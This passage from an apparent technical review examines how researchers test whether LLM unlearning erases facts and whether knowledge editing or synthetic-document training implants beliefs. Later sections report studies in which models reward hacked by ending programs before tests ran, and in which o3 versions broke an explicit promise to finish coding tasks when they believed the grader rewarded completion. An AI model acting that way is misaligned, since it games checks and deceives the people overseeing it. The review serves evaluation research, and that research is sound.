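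The noise assumption is a more serious problem. The theorem requires the noise to be independent of both C and S. But the model computes R from C, so the noise is determined by C and S. A quantity that is determined by C and S and also independent of them can't vary, which contradicts its positive variance. The assumption could hold only if the model added random noise to its hidden states.

The lower bound is also uninformative for most facts that anyone would want to erase. If S has a finite number of possible values, such as the years in a list, then so does μ_S, and its entropy power is zero, which makes the bound zero.

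The coin example still holds because it needs none of these assumptions. A step in the proof also holds. If two final hidden states differ only by a distance δ along v, the KL divergence between their next-token distributions is at most (εδ)²/2 nats. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 2, that is 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits. A hidden state can therefore carry information that barely affects the output, but experiments are needed to determine whether unlearning methods leave such information there.

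### Probes that write out the answer

To test whether erased facts were gone, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a *generative probe* for each layer. The probe is a new output matrix that starts as a copy of the model's own. Using 80% of the questions whose answers the model should have forgotten, it learns to predict the tokens of the correct answers from that layer's hidden states. It then generates answers to the other 20%.

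One MUSE question about a news article asked when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. The table compares the probe's output at layer 28 of Llama 2 7B with the model's own answer, which comes from the last layer, layer 31.

| Unlearning method | Probe at layer 28 | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2005 | 2004 |
| SimNPO | 2005 | 2000 |
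| SAM | 2005, then gibberish | 2001 |
| PARS | No year | 2012 |

NPO treats the unwanted answers as examples of bad responses. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO, and SAM makes NPO more robust to later changes in the weights. PARS, the researchers' own method, trains the model against probes of this kind.

The pattern was similar across the benchmark. Given the opening of a news article, the unlearned models reproduced little of the rest, but probes at several layers recovered much more. On questions about the news, probes at the last few layers did better than the models' own answers. On TOFU, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, almost every unlearning method leaked more in the hidden states than in the output.

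Earlier linear probes had missed this kind of leak. RMU did well when a probe only had to choose among four options, and it also had the lowest accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, at 31.2% compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But it leaked substantially more than they did when a generative probe had to write out the answers. The generative probe is also linear (a matrix followed by softmax), so the difference comes from the task. A method can scramble the ranking of four options at one position and still leave the wording of the answer decodable.

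The models also sometimes still output the erased answers. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each TOFU question, the correct one was among them 84.3% of the time for the original model, 75.9% after NPO and 96.7% after RMU. A model that had never seen the invented authors would also guess some answers correctly in 64 attempts, so these figures need a baseline.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also retrained each MUSE model for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten material. The scores below measure overlap with the original articles and with the correct answers.

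| Method | Article text, before | Article text, after | Answers, before | Answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS resisted retraining best, though by less than the paper's text implies. The text gives reductions of 61% and 19% relative to SAM, but the figures in the table work out to 35% and 10%. More importantly, two of the retrained models reproduced the articles better than the original model had. They must have learned some of the text during the 75 steps of retraining, so recovered memory can't fully explain these scores.

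### When the test supplies the answer

Any extraction method that involves training may supply the fact itself. In a *soft token attack*, an extreme case, the attacker adds a vector to the prompt that need not match any real token, and adjusts it until the model produces the desired text. According to *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), such attacks work equally well on models that never learned the text. A single soft token can elicit 150 random characters, which must come from the attack because no model had them stored in its weights.

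Ordinary tokens can carry a lot of information too. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider an attack that put 100 optimised tokens before each question and raised accuracy on nearly 1,300 questions about hazardous biology to about 55%. With a vocabulary of 32,000, 100 tokens can encode about 1,500 bits. The researchers estimate that the answers need about 1,430 bits, but this assumes the model knew every answer it got right. Allowing for guesses, 55% accuracy needs only about 380 bits. The tokens therefore had enough capacity to supply the answers, but that doesn't show that they did. The attackers had optimised them on fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how they could have held the answers to all the others.

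Generative probes have even more capacity, with about 131 million adjustable parameters each for Llama 2 7B. Testing a probe on new questions prevents it from succeeding by repeating memorised answers, but only if those questions are independent of the training questions. The TOFU set has 20 questions about each of 20 authors, so unless the split kept each author's questions together, the probe could learn about an author from the training questions and use that to answer the test questions.

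The benchmark also contains more general patterns. Feng and colleagues finetuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the facts they tested.

The remedy is to run the same test on a model that never learned the facts, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report such a comparison for their probes. Their results show that more of the answers can be decoded from the hidden states than appear in the output, but they don't show how much of that information is left over from the original training.

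Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, avoided training a probe. They finetuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on all of TOFU and another on everything except the facts to be forgotten. They then ran the second copy on a question about a missing fact, but at one layer they replaced its hidden state at the last position with the first copy's. The second copy's accuracy on the next token of the answer rose from 0.61 to 1.00. Only that vector came from a model trained on the fact, so the vector must have carried the answer.

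Replacing the hidden state already worked at intermediate layers, at a depth that varied widely from token to token. This is more informative than success at the last layer, which would be almost automatic. The starting accuracy of 0.61 also shows what share of answer tokens a model can predict without knowing the facts.

Kim and colleagues took the hidden states from a model that hadn't unlearned anything. Taking them from an unlearned model would be a good test for leftover facts. Recovering a fact this way would be strong evidence that it was still in the model, but failing to recover it could mean only that unlearning had changed the format of the hidden states.

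### How much retrained models differ from each other

A model trained without the forgotten data is the natural baseline, but one such model isn't enough, because retraining with a different random seed gives a somewhat different result. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) measured this variation using image classifiers that had to forget one of ten classes. They retrained ten models from scratch without that class and compared the hidden states of these models with those of unlearned models.

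Their main measure was *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). For each model, it calculates how similar the hidden states of every pair of images are, and then compares the two models' tables of similarities:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

Each row of X and Y is the hidden state for one image. CKA is 1 when the two tables are identical except for scale. For images of the forgotten class, CKA between pairs of retrained models was between 0.777 and 0.836. An eleventh retrained model averaged 0.800, within this range. It was less clearly typical on another measure, the direction in which its hidden states differed from the original model's, so even a genuine retrained model may not pass every test.

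All seven unlearning methods fell outside the range. The table shows the original model, a retrained model and four methods whose models never predicted the forgotten class. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe trained to recognise all ten classes.

| Model | CKA with retrained models | Probe accuracy on forgotten class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 98.2 |
| Retrained | 0.800 | 45.1 |
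| SCRUB | 0.517 | 46.0 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 74.7 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 70.2 |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 83.4 |

Like KL divergence, CKA measures the size of a difference but not its content, so a low CKA doesn't show that information remains. SCRUB and Amnesiac are further from the retrained models than the original model is, although the original has forgotten nothing. POUR-P is the closest of the four methods, yet the probe detects the forgotten class best in its hidden states. Comparing a model with the range of retrained models is more useful than CKA itself, and it works with any measure, including probe accuracy or the Information Difference Index.

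Relearning gives more direct evidence. Yong and colleagues repeatedly showed the models five images of the forgotten class and counted the passes until they recognised new images of it 90% of the time. Seven of the ten models retrained without the class reached 90%, in 44 to 48 passes. SSD took 25 to 35 passes, and a variant of POUR-P took 15 or 16 in the two runs out of three that succeeded. Both were faster than the retrained models, which suggests that they had kept something useful. SCRUB needed only 4 or 5 passes but could no longer recognise any other class. Amnesiac never reached 90%, even though a probe could still find the class in its hidden states.

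These experiments cover only image classifiers and whole classes, and training all ten reference models took less than one GPU-hour. If a language model learned the facts by finetuning, a researcher can repeat just the finetuning, but it seems necessary to do this more than once. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) reports a TOFU experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and five training seeds. For some methods, the score for how closely the result resembled a retrained model varied over nearly its full range depending on the seed.

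Matching a retrained model may also be impossible for some methods. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) examines methods that use only the data to be forgotten. The results of these methods depend on the order of the model's earlier training stages, so a method that ignores this order can't match the retrained model in every case. In one experiment, the damage to maths accuracy varied by more than 20% between models that went through the same training stages in different orders. A mismatch with the retrained model can therefore come from training history, and doesn't necessarily mean that the erased fact remains.

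### When suppression is enough

*SoK* argues that suppressing material, rather than removing it, may be enough in many commercial uses, as long as the model doesn't reproduce it under expected conditions, while data protection law may require more. Yong and colleagues accept that output tests are useful when outsiders can see only the output, but point out that this reasoning doesn't apply to models with public weights or to auditors with access to the hidden states.

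The test should therefore match what an adversary could do. If people can only send prompts, sampling many answers to many wordings of a question is more relevant than a probe. If they can finetune the model, retraining on related facts is a realistic attack. Deeb and Roger agree that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, but they still recommend aiming for removal because researchers tend to overestimate how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards.

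The answer format also affects measured accuracy. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, an optimised prompt brought accuracy to 53.9% when the model chose a letter, but only 26.3% when it wrote out the answer. A developer would draw the wrong conclusion by testing in a different format from the one they are worried about, for example by using multiple-choice accuracy to judge whether the model can still write out instructions.

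None of these tests can prove that a fact is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might not bring back V, even though V was still in the weights. *SoK* finds no theory that guarantees removal from a large language model and no experiment that conclusively verifies it. A researcher can report only that particular attacks, with a stated amount of data and training, recovered no more from the unlearned model than from models that had never seen the facts.

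## Testing whether a new fact has been taken up

When a researcher implants a new fact, the model may give the new answer while the old fact stays in its weights and comes back later. Suppose someone edits the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model so that it completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump" instead of "Joe Biden". The edited model goes back to Biden if the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

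### When the old answer comes back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, use the term *superficial editing* for cases where the edited model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts about the fact but returns to the old answer when certain text comes before the prompt. They tried three kinds of text: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that contains the old fact.

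They use two scores. One is the share of prompts on which the model outputs the old answer. The other is the share on which the old answer is more probable than the new one, whatever the model outputs. The scores can be far apart. After edits to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with MEMIT (a version of ROME for many edits at once), Wikipedia summaries brought back the old answer on only 31.8% of prompts in one dataset, but made it more probable than the new answer on 95.5%. On most of those prompts the model must have said something else entirely. (The percentages suggest that there were only 22 prompts.)

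The table shows how often the old answer came back in Llama 3 8B for facts from CounterFact. AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT and restricts its changes to protect other facts. The second column is the usual Efficacy Score (how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one) for the facts in the Wikipedia test.

| Method | New answer preferred (%) | Old answer after Wikipedia summary (%) | After repetition (%) | After question (%) |
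|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 98.3 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| ROME | 100 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

AlphaEdit has a perfect score on the usual test, yet the old answer returned in 72.5% of the Wikipedia prompts. The table covers only facts on which at least one edit had already failed, because Xie and colleagues kept a prompt only if it had brought back the old answer in a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. Estimating how often edits fail in general would require adding the same kinds of text to a random sample of edits. The selection does not explain why AlphaEdit did worse than the others on Wikipedia prompts. AlphaEdit was not used to choose the prompts, so the selection should, if anything, have made ROME, MEMIT and MEND look worse.

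A bigger worry is that all three kinds of text contain the old answer. A Wikipedia summary of Joe Biden probably mentions the presidency, and a model that has just read "Joe Biden" five times may repeat the name. One control would be to repeat a third name, such as "Barack Obama". If the edited model then answered "Obama" just as often, the test would be detecting a tendency to repeat names from the prompt rather than a surviving memory of the old fact. Another control would be to run the test on unedited facts, since persuasion scores show that added text can change a model's answers on those too.

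### Tracing the failure through the layers

To find where the new answer gets lost, Xie and colleagues used the logit lens to measure its surprisal at each layer, taking the hidden state at the last token of the subject ("States" in the example). Without the added text, the surprisal of the new answer fell gradually from layer to layer. With the text, it was higher in the earlier layers, roughly layers 5 to 15. The old answer still ranked below the new one there, so the text had apparently weakened the new answer without yet restoring the old one.

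Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without the added text, then copied a single hidden state from the run with the text into the run without it. Copying the state at the subject had the largest effect in early layers, where it lowered the new answer's probability. Copying the state at the end of the prompt had the largest effect in late layers, where it made the old answer more probable than the new one. Using the logit lens, they traced this reversal to a few late attention layers.

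They then switched off the attention heads (the separate units in an attention layer) whose own output gave the old answer a probability above 0.1. In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, the old answer's average probability fell from 0.57 to 0.36, and the new answer's rose from 0.16 to 0.21. The old answer was still more likely, so these heads account for only part of the problem.

Surprisal is useful here because it shows the new answer weakening many layers before the output changes, but it doesn't show where the old answer comes from. Attention moves information between positions, so the late heads could be retrieving a stored fact or copying "Joe Biden" from the start of the prompt. Testing whether the same heads also make the model repeat an irrelevant name would help distinguish retrieval from copying.

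### Belief depth

Superficial editing concerns one sentence and a few additions to it. Slocum and colleagues set a broader standard, *belief depth*, which is how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They test whether the model uses the fact in related tasks (generality), whether its answers stay consistent with the fact under scrutiny (robustness), and whether its hidden states represent the fact as they represent true statements.

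They implanted 24 facts, which they sorted by how plausible a model would find them.

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the model's training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the training data ended | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

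They implanted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways: with a system prompt, with AlphaEdit, and with synthetic document finetuning. To test generality, they gave the model practical tasks, asked about consequences of the fact, and asked for rough estimates that depended on it. For example, a model given the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F might be asked to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each response was consistent with the false claim or with the truth, and they excluded ambiguous responses.

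Prompts and synthetic documents both did well on these tests, although egregious facts carried over less reliably to practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It was at a disadvantage because it changes the link between a subject and an object in a short sentence, whereas the facts here were stories several paragraphs long. Slocum and colleagues split each story into single claims, but each claim needed enough context to identify the event, and extra context made the edit less precise. Adding rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help. The result shows that this kind of editing is poorly suited to complicated stories, but it is weaker evidence about how well the method changes simple facts, such as a country's capital.

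With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, making them more varied hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved generality. Varied biographies had a similar benefit in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. A researcher who asked only direct questions would conclude that 40,000 paraphrases work as well as 40,000 different documents.

The original model's probabilities also predicted success well. Before implanting any facts, Slocum and colleagues gave the model two-option questions and recorded how much probability it put on the false option. This probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in success between facts on most of their tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility were a weaker predictor. The surprisal of the false answer before implanting is worth reporting, because one method can look better than another just because it was tested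 on easier facts.

### Why prompted facts give way

The robustness tests distinguished prompts from documents. In one, a system prompt told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that supported the implanted fact. In a third, a second language model argued against the fact for four turns.

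Kansas voters rejected the 2022 amendment. When told to answer from first principles, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The model given the false claim in a prompt answered that voters had rejected the amendment. For most of the facts, document-trained models still gave the implanted version, while prompted models often did not.

A prompt adds a claim to the model's context but removes nothing from the weights. Going along with the claim is reasonable when a user wants a recipe, but when the user asks what is really true, the model can treat the claim as something it was told and fall back on what it learned in training. A prompted fact can therefore pass every test of generality and still fail when seriously challenged. The document-trained model has no such claim in its context to discount, so the robustness tests partly measure how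 easily a model can identify where a claim came from.

Slocum and colleagues checked whether document-trained models were only pretending to believe a false fact. For comparison, they told an unmodified model to pretend that the fact was true, and it scored well on ordinary questions. But when a wrong answer would have caused real harm, it abandoned the false fact much more often than the document-trained model did, at least for subtle facts and for events that predated the end of the training data.

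Whether a model learns to believe or to pretend also depends on the training. Labeling every document as false weakened only the egregious beliefs. But when a model was trained on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend, it no longer held the belief once that prompt was removed. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training taught the model a role without changing its usual, truthful way of answering.

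More reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position on whether a fact was true while reasoning no more than 10% of the time. The researchers caution that current models may not have learned to question their own beliefs, so different training could change this result.

The methods worked least well on egregious facts. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When Slocum and colleagues showed models the full true and false accounts side by side, neither prompts nor documents made the models favour the false account of an egregious fact.

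### Training a model to accept its prompt

The contrast between prompts and documents is not absolute. Sutradhar and Roger's hybrid method uses documents to train a model to accept new facts from its prompt. They counted a response as a success only if it used the fact without naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

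The trained model also did almost as well as synthetic document finetuning on questions about consequences and on rough estimates, but it gave way more often when a user pushed back. Events after the end of the training data were a particular problem, although they are the easiest to implant with documents. The model had no other information about these events, so it tended to credit the prompt.

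This work also found a side effect that could inflate any measure of uptake. Sutradhar and Roger had models complete the sentence "Is e real or fictional? It is", with e standing for a person, place or thing, and calculated

separation = mean P(real) for 24 real entities − mean P(real) for 24 fictional ones

The model trained to accept its prompt kept most of the original model's ability to tell real entities from fictional ones, while models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of it. A model trained on such documents may accept the implanted fact partly because it has become more likely to accept any claim. The test should therefore include false claims that nobody implanted. If agreement with the target claim rises from 5% to 85%, but agreement with unrelated false claims rises from 5% to 35%, then 30 points of the 80-point increase may be unrelated to the target claim.

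### Shallow belief or open mind

A model that abandons a claim when challenged may never have believed it, or it may have believed the claim and revised it in response to good evidence, as people do. A model that never revised its beliefs this way would reason poorly.

Slocum and colleagues set up an agent whose web search returned a detailed account contradicting the implanted fact, and belief in the fact fell substantially. They then gave the original model a search result that supported the false version. For most types of fact, it moved towards the falsehood about as far as the document-trained models had moved towards the truth. The original model's knowledge came from ordinary training, so a shift in response to an authoritative search result is not a sign that a belief is artificial.

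How far a belief should move also depends on how confident the model was. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, evidence E changes the odds of a claim by

log₂ (odds after) = log₂ (odds before) + log₂ [ P(E | claim true) / P(E | claim false) ]

Suppose a search result is 16 times as likely if the claim is false, which is 4 bits of evidence against it. A reasoner who was 99% sure of the claim should now be 86% sure, and one who was 80% sure should now be 20% sure. Only the second reasoner's answer changes, though both have treated the evidence the same way.

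A fair test would present equally strong evidence against an implanted fact and a genuine one to which the model initially assigned a similar probability. It would then compare how far the log-odds of each fact fall, which the final answer alone can't show. If the implanted fact's log-odds fall much further, it is less firmly established.

Some challenges to a model's answer contain no evidence. In Sutradhar and Roger's push-back test, the user first asks whether the model is sure and mentions "reliable sources", then claims to have checked authoritative references but quotes none. This claim gives the model some reason to reconsider, but less than the references themselves would. Models also abandon positions that nobody implanted, as GPT-4.1 nano often did even without any persuasive tactic. Tests would be more useful if they reported separate results for bare insistence, a claim that sources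 exist, and the actual contents of a source.

Resistance to challenge can also be misleading. When Slocum and colleagues pointed out that an implanted fact contradicted other things known about the world, document-trained models often kept asserting the fact and responded vaguely about the need for a "nuanced understanding". The fact persisted, but a model that had integrated it well would either explain the contradiction or become less certain.

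### What a truth probe responds to

Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on a model's hidden states for 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, such as whether an entity was a company or a plant. They applied the probe to pairs of statements, one with the implanted answer and one with the original answer. A pair counted as a success only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false. Independent coin tosses would succeed 25% of the time.

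Both prompts and synthetic documents scored highly on the probe, except on the most egregious facts. This makes it harder to read the probe as a measure of belief, because models easily gave up the prompted facts. The probe may have detected what the model was treating as true in that conversation, which can differ from what it would say when challenged.

In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any linear direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the last one, repeating this for each subject. They included true implanted facts so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising synthetic training. They report that the probe detected most of the implanted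 falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about events just before it.

The probe may still have been detecting something other than truth. When its direction was broken down into more interpretable parts, some responded to false statements, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or conventional. The synthetic documents also used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, probably because the model that wrote them repeatedly presented the false fact as an unexpected discovery. A probe could therefore pick out an implanted falsehood by its association with surprise, even if the model being tested fully accepted it.

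A truth probe measures whatever separated the true statements from the false ones in its training data, which may be truth, familiarity or tone. It could be tested on surprising truths, such as "A day on Venus is longer than its year", and dull falsehoods, such as a wrong opening date for a minor railway station. If the probe gets these right, tone is a less likely explanation. Rewriting the synthetic documents in a flat style and repeating the experiment would also test whether tone explains the result. Even then, the probe would still have to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, that changing the representation should change what the model does.

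Sutradhar and Roger read hidden states with a *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens that estimates how a hidden state in a middle layer would affect the final one. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact. In the model trained to accept its prompt, they appeared no more strongly for a false fact than for a true one.

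This is encouraging, but the evidence is the absence of a signal. The model had read hundreds of thousands of documents that stated false things without expressing doubt, and it may have learned not to form such words while still distinguishing true from false in some other way. The researchers had also fitted the lens to the original model, so the lens may work less well on the model after training.

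### From beliefs to decisions

Another way to test an implanted belief is to see whether it causes the decisions it should. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about what a *grader* rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work. They trained two copies of the same model on matching sets of documents with opposite claims. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

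They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards completion (%) | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
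| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

If we toss a coin to choose which copy gets the task, the mutual information between the toss and the copy's decision is 0.02 bits for the early version and 0.50 bits for the late one, so a single decision by the late version is fairly good evidence of which documents it was given.

Comparing two copies of a model with opposite implants is better than comparing one model before and after an implant. Any document training might change a model's style or draw its attention to a subject, and comparing the two copies largely removes such shared effects. In the early version of o3, for example, both sets of documents made broken promises rarer than before, and Højmark and colleagues suspect this was because both contained so much about honesty.

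A large difference shows that the documents changed something that the model acts on. A small difference could mean that the early version didn't absorb the claims about the grader, or that it absorbed them but had no goal of satisfying the grader. To distinguish these cases, the researcher also needs to ask each copy directly what the grader rewards. If both copies answer as their documents say but act alike, they have absorbed the claims but don't use them in that decision.

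### From beliefs to later learning

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) moved further from the original questions and tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. They studied reward hacking, such as ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to do this sometimes start to behave badly in unrelated situations too. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this case can prevent the wider effect.

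Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by implanting a belief in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. By the usual tests, the model took up the belief. It expressed the belief more than the original model did, applied it in related tasks, defended it in debate, and judged its own reward hacking less harshly.

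They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, until it reward hacked almost every time. The belief did not reduce misbehaviour, which was measured by a combined score where higher is worse. The four runs that started from the document-trained model scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs that started from the ordinary model. Runs with the instruction in the prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to reward hack.

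Here a sentence in the prompt succeeded and documents failed, the reverse of the robustness results. Which method implants a belief "more deeply" therefore depends on what the model is supposed to do with the belief.

Jose and Stastny also trained another copy on about 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends on its results. After learning to reward hack, this copy gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical choices much more often. Neither the documents nor reward hacking had much effect alone. They conclude that documents can create a new association between two traits but do not easily override one that the model already has.

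That conclusion rests on one model and one set of coding problems, and the researchers acknowledge that the distinction is a simplification, since the failed documents were also meant to create a new link between reward hacking and helpfulness. The documents had already made the model somewhat worse on one test of misbehaviour before the reinforcement learning began, though the result held without that test. It is also debatable whether "reward hacking is acceptable" is a fact. A model could accept that developers welcome reward hacking and still pick up bad habits from practising it, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced the reward, regardless of what the model believes. The experiment does show that researchers can't predict the effects of further training from the fact that a model passes every test in the belief-depth set.

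### Beliefs that the training text never states

In all these experiments, the documents or prompts stated the claim. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) left it unstated in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone with a particular belief about themselves. The six beliefs were that the person is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. Words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

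Clinicians wrote the test, a questionnaire with 96 situations. Each situation had six possible replies, one for each belief, and the reply with the lowest surprisal per token counted as the model's choice. Some questions asked for immediate reactions, as in the training. Others asked about things the training had not covered, such as how the model would cope, what it would remember, or how it would explain an event. On this second group, the trained belief's share of choices rose from 16.7%, the rate expected by chance, to between 31% and 41%, depending on the model.

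A general change of mood could produce part of this, since a gloomy model would choose all three negative replies more often. But among the choices with the right mood, 46% to 52% matched the trained belief, compared with the 33% expected from mood alone. The belief of being unlovable was an exception, because training on it raised "worthless" more than "unlovable". Copying phrases doesn't explain the result either, since there was a 15-point shift even in the third of questions where the matching reply had the least advantage in similarity to the training text.

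Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences in other forms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The model's judgements about other people changed about as much as its judgements about itself, so it may have learned something about people in general, not only about itself.

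Some models were trained on the reactions of a capable person and others on the reactions of an incapable one. The second group was about three to six times as likely to reply "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly, even though the questions had nothing to do with feelings. A test that marked "I don't know" as wrong would have counted those facts as lost.

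## Controls, sampling error and a worked verdict

One control compares models trained on a capable person's reactions with models trained on an incapable person's reactions. This separates the effect of the belief from the effect of the training itself. A full assessment of an intervention needs several comparisons of this kind.

| Control | What it is | False conclusion it blocks |
|---|---|---|
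| Placebo | The same format and amount of text, without the target fact | The fact caused the change (any similar text would have) |
| Style-only intervention | Training that changes how the model answers but contains no new facts | The model gained or lost knowledge (only its way of answering changed) |
| Repeated seeds | The same intervention run again with different random choices | One method beats another (two runs of one method differ as much) |
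| Held-out paraphrases | Wordings that the intervention never used | The model learned the fact (it learned a string of words) |
| Unrelated facts | Questions whose answers should stay the same | The change was specific (all the answers moved) |
| A model that never met the fact | The untouched model for an implanted fact, a retrained one for an erased fact | The intervention taught the fact or left traces of it (the model could guess it) |

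### Matching the placebo

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) uses placebos for both prompts and weights to test whether small code models repair failed programs better when they get information about their errors. An intervention must beat the untouched model, and then a placebo of the same form. If it beats only the untouched model, İşcan attributes the improvement to its form.

In the prompt version, the placebo kept the layout of the error report but removed its content. Out of 40 hard tasks, the models passed the public tests on 10 with the real report and on 12 with the placebo. In the weight version, the placebo was training on error reports from other tasks. The models solved 8 tasks after training on the real reports, 8 without this training, and 10 after the placebo. These differences are too small to show that the placebo is better, and İşcan doesn't claim that the conditions are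 equivalent. Without the placebo, though, a researcher could easily have credited any improvement to the content of the reports.

For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, a good placebo would be the same number of synthetic documents about cakes, written by the same model in the same formats, but without oven temperatures. The subject has to match because training on a narrow subject changes the model's hidden states even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared hidden states on the first few tokens of random web text before and after such training. The average difference, decoded into words, pointed to the training subject. For a model trained on false baking facts, the top words included "Culinary". A placebo about trains would leave different traces, so a probe could tell the two models apart without detecting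 anything about temperatures. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces, though it sometimes made the model learn the target less well. The placebo should therefore contain the same share of ordinary text as the intervention's training data.

### When the placebo is about something else

One researcher trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on synthetic documents about three false claims: bad baking advice (such as putting frozen butter in the batter), a dwarf planet discovered in 2024, and mathematics whose results depend on where you are. A probe then gave each of 40 plain statements a probability of being true. "The Great Wall of China is in China" should score near 1, and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games" near 0. The table shows the averages for the 8-billion-parameter model, including three control datasets. (Some gaps differ slightly from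 the subtraction because of rounding.)

| Training data | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Control: flight-booking conversations | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Control: truthful assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Control: solutions to maths problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| False baking advice | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
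| False mathematics | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The two sets of conversations left the probabilities close to 0 and 1, while the false claims moved them closer together. Retraining the probe after the intervention didn't remove the effect. The researcher concluded that false claims specifically make truth and falsehood harder to separate.

The maths solutions weaken that conclusion. Nobody designed them to implant a falsehood, yet they narrowed the gap by 0.13, more than the false baking advice did (0.10) and almost as much as the average for the three false claims (0.15). Like the false documents, they did this by lowering the scores of true statements. A researcher who had used only the flight-booking data would have blamed falsehood for an effect that a change of subject and genre can produce alone. Falsehood may still contribute, since the false mathematics documents narrowed the gap most,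 but they also differ from worked solutions in genre. A control set of *true* synthetic documents on the same subject would settle the question.

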